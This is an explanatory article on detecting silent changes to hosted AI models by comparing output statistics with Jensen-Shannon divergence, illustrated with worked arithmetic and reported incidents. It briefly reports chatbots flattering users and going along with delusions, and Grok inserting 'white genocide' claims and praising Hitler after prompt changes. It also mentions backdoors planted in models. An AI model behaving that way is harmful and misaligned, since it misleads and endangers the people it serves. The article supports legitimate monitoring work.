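# Detecting silent changes in hosted AI models with Jensen-Shannon divergence

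## What silent changes are and how output statistics could reveal them

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers. Users send it text and get text back over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider keeps the weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and the software that runs them. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model, so a model that four companies offer has at least four endpoints. Nobody outside the provider can inspect what runs at an endpoint, and the provider can change it without changing the model's name. A silent change is any change to what an endpoint returns that nobody tells its users about, whether it was deliberate or caused by a faulty server.

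Many people assume that such changes do not happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who build software on an endpoint, researchers who need repeatable experiments, and regulators who check a model once and then assume the same model stays in service. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that produces text.) These groups can check the assumption without the provider's help by keeping statistics on the outputs and watching for shifts. This is difficult because an unchanged model also gives different answers to the same question.

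### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The probability of token i is

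P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature T = 1, and 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

Real endpoints often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests also tend to run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. The values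 fluctuated around their averages throughout. Two different answers to one prompt are therefore not evidence that anything has changed.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

The most obvious silent change is to the model's weights. A provider can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), replace it with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or quantise the weights, which means storing them at lower precision so that the model is cheaper to run. Other changes leave the weights alone. The operator can edit the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text and usually hidden from the user, and one new line can alter every answer. The provider can also change the routing, which determines which server or model handles a request, the inference software (the code and compilers that run the model), or the hardware. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in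 LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) include all of these among the changes a detector might encounter. Their earlier paper adds a backdoor that an attacker or an insider plants in the model.

Some endpoint names include a version number or a date, which users reasonably read as a promise to serve one fixed model. Others are aliases that the provider can point to a different model at any time. OpenAI warns on its *Chat Latest* page that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated" and recommends a different model for production use. It also logs such updates in its public changelog, most recently on October 7, 2026, so not every change under a fixed name is silent.

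Even a publicly announced change can go unnoticed by users who miss the announcement. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. The company had announced this publicly, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that any program still calling the old name would just have started getting the new model's answers.

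### Documented cases

Users' impressions don't reliably show whether a model has changed. In April 2024, people complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file, software and temperature had not changed since then (quoted in Willison, 2024). Similar complaints sixteen months later were correct.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, dates the first fault to August 5, 2025. It degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, got worse from August 29, and lasted until September 4. The later technical postmortem, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises, describes three overlapping bugs:

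- A routing error, which at its worst hour, on August 31, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A compiler bug in the step that picks out the most probable tokens, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, and nothing in the record contradicts this. The bugs still went undetected for weeks. The routing error affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests even in the worst hour, which helps explain why. If a monitor had sorted all Sonnet 4 answers into categories, the error could not have moved any category's share by more than 16 percentage points, and for most of August the change would have been far smaller.

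Anthropic had more trouble in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour, and it fixed the bug on April 10. From April 16 to 20, the system prompt contained a line limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. That line caused a 3% drop on one test when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations than it had run before release.

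The API was unaffected, so a monitor sending it test prompts would have correctly reported no change while people using the product were getting worse code. The first of the three changes was not entirely silent, since a dialog box in the product explained it. Anthropic writes that the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

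Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, is at the other extreme, with three system-prompt incidents in 2025. In February it briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an employee made another unauthorised change. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that for a few hours Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. The third change, on July 7, was a botched update that brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to fear offending the "politically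 correct". The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

People noticed the last two without statistics, but the Grok cases show that a few lines of text can change a model's behavior even when its weights stay the same. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, which is welcome but covers only one kind of change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer in tests that April even though, by xAI's account, the prompt was the same. The outlet suspects fine-tuning or some other control, but outsiders can check that guess only against the model's outputs.

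*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a large change in how a model alias behaved. The study tested whether chatbots feed delusional thinking. In each test, another model, Kimi K2, played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user through a 20-turn conversation. A version of GPT-5 graded every reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery and going along with a delusion, and positive ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. An earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, had run the same kind of test on the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025 and found roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of SpiralBench's prompts in early October, they found more positive behaviour than negative.

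Any change in the testing was probably too small to explain this reversal, because the endpoint for the older GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds. The size of the reversal is less certain. By GPT-5's grades, the October gap was again about tenfold, in the other direction, but the study's human graders scored the October conversations at 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of 2.6. Each round also had only 14 conversations, with no second run in the same month to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. OpenAI's documentation said that this name pointed to whatever snapshot ChatGPT was currently using, so users could have known that the model would change, but not when or how.

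Concern about silent changes goes back at least to 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both at the same time as dated snapshots, so the change wasn't strictly silent, but the comparison gave a first idea of how much one update can change a model's behavior. GPT-4 was asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and it was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version had stopped reasoning step by step and called nearly every number composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%. It also answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%.

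Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between its March and June versions. They also ran each version twice and compared the answers, a check that later studies often skip. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. These baselines are needed to judge how much of the 27% came from random sampling.

### Detection as a comparison of two samples

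A model's outputs follow some distribution P in an earlier period and Q in a later one. The observer has only a sample from each and must decide whether P = Q, which is a standard problem in statistics. Chauvin and colleagues consider two endpoints (or one endpoint at two times) equivalent only if their responses have the same distribution for every possible prompt. Nobody can test every prompt, so any practical test checks only part of this condition.

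A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the false-alarm rate and the power, so a claim to have detected a change means little without the test's false-alarm rate.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares measuring a model to using a laboratory scale, which a careful user first checks by weighing the same object twice. He imagines a study reporting that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. Whether that is a real change depends on the sample size. With 1,000 answers in each run, the counts are 4 and 9. If 13 misaligned answers fall at random into two equal runs, the split is at least that uneven 27% of the time, so the result is very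 weak evidence of a change. With 10,000 answers in each run, the counts are 40 and 90, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

### The proposed pipeline

The detection method adapts one that Kang and Zadorozhny devised for process monitoring. Its six steps are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a company uses a hosted model to answer its customers' questions.

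The monitor first *collects* outputs, saving each one with its arrival time. It then *symbolises* them by applying a fixed rule that gives each output one label from a finite alphabet. The three symbols here are full answer, partial answer and refusal. Next it *counts* the symbols in each window, which is a stretch of time or a set number of outputs. Suppose each window holds 1,000 outputs. The first contains 900 full answers, 60 partial answers and 40 refusals, and the second contains 840, 70 and 90.

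The fourth step is to compare the windows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence summarizes the difference between two sets of proportions in one number. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693 nats, when the windows have no symbol in common. (Nats are the unit used with natural logarithms.) For the two windows above, it is 0.0056 nats, which looks negligible.

The fifth step, the *test*, therefore estimates how large the divergence gets when nothing has changed. One way is to pool all 2,000 outputs, shuffle them, split them into two halves, compute the divergence between the halves, and repeat thousands of times. With three symbols and 1,000 outputs per window, the divergence between shuffled halves averages about 0.0005. The observed value is eleven times that, and fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would reach it, so in the last step the company's monitor raises an *alarm*.

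This method is appealing because the company can use text it already has, without access to the weights or cooperation from the provider. The drawback is that the rule in the second step discards everything about an output except its label. If the model began giving wrong answers in the same confident tone, all three counts could remain unchanged.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change in outputs. The extra refusals might come from new safety training, a line in the system prompt or a misrouted batch of requests. They might also come from customers who have started asking about something else, in which case the model hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate the possible causes in their own test, reasoning that any systematic difference can break an application or spoil an experiment.

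An alarm also doesn't mean that the model has got worse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it is 0.0056 whether refusals rise from 40 to 90 or fall from 90 to 40. Somebody has to read the outputs to judge whether the model is worse, and the answer can depend on what they want from it. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks. When the researchers removed those marks, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70% over the same period.

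## How Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of symbols

The 0.0056 nats for the company's two windows came from a formula based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a symbol is. The arithmetic is easier to follow in a new example with larger shifts. Suppose the monitor sorts answers into full answers, hedged answers (which help, but with heavy warnings) and refusals. Their shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in week 1, and 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 in week 2, so ten percentage points have moved from full answers to refusals.

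### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Claude Shannon's theory of information treats rare events as more informative than common ones. A symbol with probability p carries −ln p nats of information, so in week 1 a full answer carries 0.22 nats and a refusal carries 3.00. Entropy is the average over all symbols:

H(P) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

A symbol that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is zero when every output has the same symbol, and it reaches its maximum, ln B, when all B symbols in the alphabet are equally common. Week 2 has a higher entropy than week 1 (0.819 nats compared with 0.613) because its shares are more even.

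A monitor that tracks only entropy can miss a change, because entropy doesn't depend on which symbol has which share. If full answers and refusals swapped shares, the entropy would stay the same. Osaki (2026), in *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions*, gives an example of two distributions over ten categories. They contain the same ten probabilities in a different order, so their entropies are equal, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 16% of its maximum.

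The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does compare the distributions symbol by symbol:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Data compression offers one way to understand D(P‖Q). An efficient code gives short labels to common symbols and long labels to rare ones. D(P‖Q) is the average extra length per symbol from storing P's outputs with a code designed for Q. Storing week 1's outputs with week 2's code adds an average of 0.052 nats per symbol, and the reverse adds 0.071 nats. If P contains a symbol that Q lacks, the code has no label for it, so the divergence is infinite.

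### The entropy of the average minus the average entropy

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both the asymmetry and the infinity by comparing each window with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2. Zunino, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance*, give two equivalent formulas:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

In the example, M is 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, with an entropy of 0.7306 nats. The two weeks' entropies average 0.7158 nats. The divergence is the difference, 0.0147 nats, or 0.021 bits after dividing by ln 2. The second formula gives the same answer because the KL divergences from M are 0.0170 nats for week 1 and 0.0125 for week 2, and their mean is 0.0147.

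Jensen-Shannon divergence is named partly after Johan Jensen, whose inequality guarantees that a mixture of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average. Jianhua Lin's *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy* (1991) established the measure under its present name. *On the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) traces it to Sibson, who called it the information radius in 1969. The measure has long been used on sequences of symbols. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) used it to divide DNA into stretches with stable statistics, much as a monitor does with a stream of outputs.

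Coding theory gives a reason to use M as the reference point. In *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008) imagine an observer who knows both distributions but not which one produced each symbol, and so must use a single code for both. The code designed for M wastes the least on average, and the amount it wastes is exactly the JSD. In the example, using week 1's code for both weeks would waste 0.036 nats per output, compared with 0.0147 for M's code.

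Because the formula is a sum over symbols, it splits into one contribution from each:

c_i = ½p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½q_i ln(q_i / m_i)

Here m_i is the symbol's share in M. Full answers contribute 0.0017 nats, hedged answers nothing, and refusals 0.0131. Full answers and refusals both moved by ten percentage points, but refusals account for 89% of the divergence because they tripled while full answers fell by only an eighth. An engineer who gets an alarm can use this breakdown to decide which outputs to read first.

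Windows often contain different numbers of outputs. The weighted form handles this with weights π_P and π_Q that add up to 1:

JSD_π(P, Q) = H(π_P P + π_Q Q) − π_P H(P) − π_Q H(Q)

If week 1 had 3,000 outputs and week 2 had 1,000, the natural weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, which make the mixture equal to the pooled counts. The divergence would then be 0.0120 nats. Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti (2017), in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence*, used weights of this kind to locate a change. They generated 500 sequences of 1,000 binary symbols in which the share of one symbol dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 halfway through. They moved a dividing line along each sequence and weighted the two sides by their lengths. The average divergence peaked at position 500, where the change was.

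The same idea extends to k windows:

JSD_π(P_1, …, P_k) = H(Σ_j π_j P_j) − Σ_j π_j H(P_j)

This gives one number for a whole month, but it doesn't show which week differed. It can also be smaller than the divergence between two of the weeks. If a third week had the same shares as week 2, the equally weighted divergence among all three would be 0.0125.

### What one output reveals about its window

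Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of two weeks, picks an output at random from that week, and shows a colleague only its symbol. JSD also measures how much the colleague can learn from the symbol about which week was chosen.

Before seeing the symbol, the colleague's uncertainty about the week is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A hedged answer doesn't help, since the two weeks have equally many. After a full answer, the odds are 53 to 47 in favor of week 1, which reduces the uncertainty by only 0.002 nats. A refusal is three times as likely to come from week 2, so the odds become 75 to 25 and the uncertainty falls by 0.131 nats. Full answers turn up 75% of the time, hedged answers 15% and refusals 10%, so the average reduction is

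0.75 × 0.0022 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.1308 = 0.0147 nats

This is the JSD, and the three terms are the contributions calculated above. Information theorists call the average reduction the mutual information between the symbol X and the window label W. The general proof takes one line. With equal weights, X has distribution M overall and distribution P or Q once the window is known, so

I(X; W) = H(X) − H(X | W) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) = JSD(P, Q)

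The same argument gives the weighted form when the weights are unequal. Briët and colleagues describe the quantity as the transmission rate of a channel. Here, the window would be the message and the symbol would be the received signal. Mutual information also obeys a chain rule, which helps separate changes in the model from changes in what its users ask.

In the example, a single output supplies about 2% of the information needed to identify which week it came from. Evidence from many outputs adds up, so a divergence of 0.0147 nats can be a clear change in windows of thousands of outputs but noise in windows of thirty.

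### Why its properties suit monitoring

With two equally weighted windows, JSD can't exceed ln 2, because a symbol can't give more information about which window it came from than the entropy of that choice. With unequal weights, the maximum is the entropy of the weights, for example 0.562 nats for weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With k windows, it is at most ln k. This limit gives dashboards a fixed scale and prevents a single strange window from overwhelming a monthly average.

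However, a divergence at either end of the scale describes only the symbols, not whatever produced them. Mateos, Riveaud and Lamberti (2017), in *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence*, generated number sequences from simple formulas and encoded each sequence with an alphabet of 256 patterns of rises and falls. One formula, the sine circle map, scored 0.693 against six of the others, so it shared practically no patterns with them. The divergence between two different formulas, the logistic map and the tent map, rounded to 0.000. Two different AI models could likewise match if the alphabet didn't capture what distinguished them.

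Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so there is no need to choose one window as the reference. This is useful for comparing any two weeks from a long log, but it matters less when there is an obvious baseline, such as the week the company approved the model.

JSD also stays finite when a symbol is missing from one window, as often happens with rare symbols. A symbol with share s in one window and none in the other contributes exactly ½s ln 2. One refusal among 1,000 outputs, after a week with none, adds 0.00035 nats to the JSD but makes the KL divergence of the new week from the old one infinite.

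The last property concerns the square root of JSD. It is a true metric, which means that it satisfies the triangle inequality: going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Briët and colleagues credit the proof to Endres and Schindelin, whose own abstract, in *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003), describes a bounded metric that is a "close relative" of JSD. JSD without the square root isn't a metric, as Osán and colleagues show, and this has a practical consequence for slow drift. Suppose that refusals rise by another ten points in week 3, again at the expense of full answers:

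| Comparison | JSD (nats) | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 to week 2 | 0.0147 | 0.121 |
| Week 2 to week 3 | 0.0082 | 0.091 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.0230 | 0.212 |
| Week 1 to week 3 directly | 0.0436 | 0.209 |

The total change is nearly twice the sum of the two weekly divergences. Adding the weekly JSDs therefore underestimates how far the model has drifted. The gap grows with the number of steps, and ten equal weekly changes can produce a total divergence a hundred times the size of each one. The sum of the square roots of the weekly JSDs is always an upper limit on the square root of the total JSD.

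The square root also causes mistakes. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a function for JSD that returns the square root rather than JSD itself. Zunino and colleagues also divide the square root by its maximum, and Osaki divides JSD by ln 2. The same two weeks can therefore appear as 0.0147 (JSD), 0.021 (Osaki), 0.121 (SciPy) or 0.146 (Zunino and colleagues). An alarm threshold copied from one convention into another would be wrong by up to a factor of ten.

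### How other measures treat empty and rare symbols

Banks already do something similar with loan applicants. They use the Population Stability Index (PSI) to check whether current applicants resemble the people whose records went into a credit-scoring model. Its formula is

PSI(P, Q) = Σ_i (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i)

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) shows that this is the sum of the two KL divergences, D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P). It is therefore symmetric, but still infinite when a symbol appears in only one window. Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, ½Σ_i |p_i − q_i|. This is the fraction of outputs that would have to change symbol to make one window's shares match the other's.

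The next table gives each measure's value for the two weeks, and then for a version in which week 1 has no refusals and its shares are 0.85, 0.15 and 0.

| Measure | Original example | No refusals in week 1 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, week 1 from week 2 | 0.052 | 0.165 | none |
| KL, week 2 from week 1 | 0.071 | infinite | none |
| PSI | 0.123 | infinite | none |
| JSD | 0.0147 | 0.0556 | 0.693 |
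| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |

The usual remedy for the infinite values is smoothing, which gives every symbol a small share. Osaki replaces each share p_i with (1 − λ)p_i + λ/B, where λ is a small constant. The result then depends on λ, a problem JSD avoids because it needs no smoothing. In the version without refusals, PSI is 0.60 with λ = 0.01 and 1.29 with λ = 0.0001, and the data give no reason to prefer either λ.

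Sudjianto and Burakov nevertheless prefer PSI for monitoring because they consider it more sensitive to shifts. They also warn that one rare category can dominate PSI and cause false alarms. In their illustration, however, a category that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of bad borrowers adds only 0.006 to the PSI for those borrowers. The serious distortion comes from categories that are empty or almost empty in one sample. For small changes in symbols that are reasonably common in both windows, JSD is about one eighth of PSI. (In the example, an eighth of 0.123 is 0.0154, and the JSD is 0.0147.) The two measures then rank changes in nearly the same order, so PSI's larger numbers give it no real advantage once each measure has its own calibrated threshold.

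PSI's familiar cut-offs, its other supposed advantage, disagree with each other. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) quote a rule of thumb under which a value from 0.1 to 0.25 is a small change. Sudjianto and Burakov quote another, under which anything above 0.10 is significant and the model should be recalibrated. The example's 0.123 is therefore a small change under the first rule but a significant one under the second. Neither rule accounts for the number of outputs or the size of the alphabet, although du Pisanie and colleagues note that the values PSI reaches by chance depend on both.

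Total variation works with empty symbols, and Corander and colleagues note that it is effectively the only measure in its broad family that is a metric without taking a square root. It also determines how well someone can guess which of two equally likely weeks a single output came from. The best possible success rate is 50% plus half the total variation. In the example, guessing week 2 after a refusal and week 1 after a full answer achieves this rate, which is 55%.

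Total variation gives no extra weight to rare symbols. A rise in refusals from 5% to 15% counts the same as a rise from 45% to 55%, although the first is a tripling. Inequalities in Corander and colleagues' paper imply that, for a total variation of v, JSD lies between v²/2 and v ln 2. At v = 0.10, the limits are 0.005 and 0.069. If the shares of two symbols change from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, JSD is almost at the lower limit. If a symbol with a 10% share vanishes and a new one takes its place, JSD is at the upper limit, nearly 14 times the lower one. JSD is the better choice for a monitor that should react to new or once-rare behavior, but total variation is easier to explain to a manager.

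### Symbols with similar meanings

None of these measures accounts for what the symbols mean. Osán and colleagues write JSD as a sum in which each symbol's term depends only on its own share in the two windows, so the formula does not reflect that a hedged answer is closer to a full answer than a refusal is. If full answers, hedged answers and refusals start with shares of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, moving ten percentage points from full answers to either of the other two categories gives the same JSD, 0.0102 nats.

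This can make a trivial change produce a higher JSD than an important one. Suppose the alphabet has separate symbols for "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to help with that". If 5% of outputs are refusals in both weeks, and all switch from one wording to the other, JSD is 0.0347 nats, more than twice the figure for the week in which refusals tripled.

An energy distance avoids this problem by starting from a distance between individual outputs. It takes twice the average distance between an output from one window and an output from the other, then subtracts the average distance between two outputs within each window. Suppose full and hedged answers are 1 unit apart, hedged answers and refusals are 2 apart, and full answers and refusals are 3 apart. Moving ten percentage points from full to hedged answers gives an energy distance of 0.02, and moving them to refusals gives 0.06. The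 two refusal wordings could be a tiny distance apart, so a switch between them would produce a very small energy distance.

A kernel distance, also called maximum mean discrepancy, works the same way but starts from similarity scores. It adds the average similarities within the two windows and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Neither method needs an alphabet, since software can measure the distance or similarity between two whole texts. But a poorly chosen measure can hide a change, just as a coarse alphabet can.

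## Symbol order, Markov chains and stationary distributions

The measures described so far depend only on how often each symbol occurs, so shuffling the outputs within a window does not change them. Kang and Zadorozhny (2018), in *Process Monitoring Using Maximum Sequence Divergence*, tried to make the comparison sensitive to order by replacing the symbol shares with the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. The two are almost identical in most windows, so their method is nearly as insensitive to order as counting symbols. Other methods do capture order, but the order of a hosted model's outputs often comes from its users.

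### Kang and Zadorozhny's method

Kang and Zadorozhny built the method for streams of numbers, such as electricity readings, so it first converts the numbers into symbols. They mostly use SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation), which standardises the series, cuts it into segments of equal length, averages each segment and assigns each average a letter. The boundaries between letters are set so that all the letters are about equally common. Suppose a monitor records the average length of a model's responses every hour, and the averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. With three letters, the boundaries are at about 178 and 222 words, so hours averaging 170, 190 and 240 words become a, b and c. The boundaries must stay fixed from window to window, because standardising each window separately would hide a general rise in length.

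The next step is to count transitions. If symbol j comes straight after symbol i a total of n_ij times in a window, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

H_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A short window may lack some transitions altogether, and its chain may then have no single long-run distribution. Kang and Zadorozhny solve this with damping, which they take from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages:

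G_ij = d H_ij + (1 − d)/B

The damped chain follows the observed transitions with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random symbol. If nothing follows a symbol in the window, the chain moves from it to any symbol with equal probability. PageRank originally used d = 0.85. Kang and Zadorozhny use 0.99 in all their experiments because lower values make the windows look more alike.

When outputs are independent, damping changes a share p to dp + (1 − d)/B, as the smoothing in Osaki's paper does. In the earlier example, where refusals rose from 5% to 15%, damping reduces the JSD from 0.0147 nats to 0.0141 with d = 0.99 and to 0.0081 with d = 0.85.

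The stationary distribution is the set of long-run shares π that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged:

π_j = Σ_i π_i G_ij

Each window now has one such distribution, and the last step compares them all at once using the JSD with equal weights. Kang and Zadorozhny take logarithms to base B, the alphabet size, which adds a fifth convention to those already mentioned. Two windows with no symbol in common score 1 if the alphabet has two symbols, 0.63 if it has three and 0.30 if it has ten. This decline comes entirely from the choice of base, since the value in nats is 0.693 for any alphabet size, but the paper partly attributes it to finer categories diluting the differences.

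The monitor raises an alarm if the divergence among m windows exceeds

χ²(1 − α; (B − 1)(m − 1)) / (2N ln B)

Here N is the total number of symbols in all the windows, α is the intended false-alarm rate, and the numerator is a value from the chi-square distribution. For two windows of 100 symbols and an alphabet of three, the threshold is 0.0136 at α = 0.05 and 0.0210 at α = 0.01. The formula assumes that the symbols are independent, although the method is meant to detect dependence between them.

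Kang and Zadorozhny illustrate the method with a stock index that goes up (U) or down (D). They use five windows of 16 symbols, each with eight U's and eight D's, so the stationary distributions change while the shares of U and D stay the same. The divergence is 0.136 between the last two windows and 0.106 among all five. The five-window divergence is high enough for an alarm at α = 0.05, but not at α = 0.01, where the threshold is 0.120.

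### Results on four datasets

The paper compares this method with several others, including KL divergence and measures that count mismatched symbols. It uses two synthetic datasets and two real ones:

- 30,000 random numbers, in which runs of 900 from a uniform distribution alternate with runs of 300 from a bell curve.
- 30,000 values from a process whose mean jumps every 1,000 values.
- Daily wind speeds, for finding the change points between normal days and days with high ozone.
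- 137,568 electricity readings from the border between Croatia and Bosnia, for detecting surges above 20 megawatt-hours.

Kang and Zadorozhny evaluate each measure by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison involving a change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without a change, so random guessing gives 0.5.

JSD generally did well, but the evidence for using stationary distributions is weaker. On the first dataset, plain shares did slightly better, as expected, since the values were drawn independently and had no order to capture. On the electricity data, stationary distributions did better in most settings, although plain shares were about as good when the comparison covered more windows. On the wind data, every measure got worse as the alphabet grew, until none was useful. Kang and Zadorozhny partly blame the short windows, which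 held only 14 symbols. These results don't fully support their conclusion that JSD with stationary distributions "is proved to outperform others."

Stationary distributions also improved the KL divergence when the alphabet was large. Damping alone could explain this, since it gives every missing symbol a small probability, which keeps the KL divergence finite. The AUC results can't validate the threshold formula, because AUC measures how well a score ranks the comparisons, not how often a particular threshold would cause false alarms.

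### Why stationary distributions return the plain shares

The chain enters and leaves every position in a window once, except that it only leaves the first and only enters the last. Let r_i be the number of times it leaves symbol i, which is the count of i without the window's last symbol. Let c_j be the number of times it enters j, which is the count of j without the first symbol. In a window of n symbols, take the plain shares r_i/(n − 1) and apply one step of the undamped chain:

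Σ_i [r_i/(n − 1)] × [n_ij/r_i] = Σ_i n_ij/(n − 1) = c_j/(n − 1)

If the window begins and ends with the same symbol, c_j equals r_j for every symbol, so the plain shares are already stationary. Otherwise, c_j and r_j differ by one for the first and last symbols and are equal for all others. The order of the symbols in between does not affect this result.

That difference of one count can still matter if the window rarely switches between symbols. Suppose a window of U's and D's starts with U and ends with D. If it switches from U to D s times, it switches back s − 1 times, so the stationary odds of U against D are (s − 1)/s times the odds in the counts r_i. The correction is 1% when s = 100, but when s = 1 the odds are zero and only damping keeps U in the distribution.

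In the window UDUDUDUD, each symbol always leads to the other, so the stationary distribution is (0.5, 0.5). In the window UUUUDDDD, U leads to D one time in four and D never leads to U. With d = 0.85, the damped probabilities are 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.2875 for U to D and 0.075 for D to U. U's long-run share is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.2875), or 0.21, so the distribution is about (0.21, 0.79). The JSD between the two windows' distributions is 0.07 bits, so the method seems to detect the difference in order.

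Adding one more U gives UUUUDDDDU. Now D also leads to U one time in four, so the distribution returns to (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence falls to zero. The symbols still come in long runs, but the method can no longer distinguish this window from strict alternation. If a stream keeps repeating UUUUDDDD, a window that starts four symbols later contains DDDDUUUU. Its distribution is the opposite, (0.79, 0.21), although the process is the same.

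The following table gives the divergence of both windows from UDUDUDUD, in bits. The last column compares the shares of adjacent pairs of symbols.

| Window | Plain shares | Stationary, d = 0.85 | Stationary, d = 0.99 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUUUDDDD | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| UUUUDDDDU | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

With Kang and Zadorozhny's preferred d of 0.99, the value for UUUUDDDD exceeds their 5% threshold, which is 0.17 for two windows of eight symbols, even though the two windows have identical counts. The threshold accounts for chance variation in the counts but not for the extra variation that comes from where a window begins and ends.

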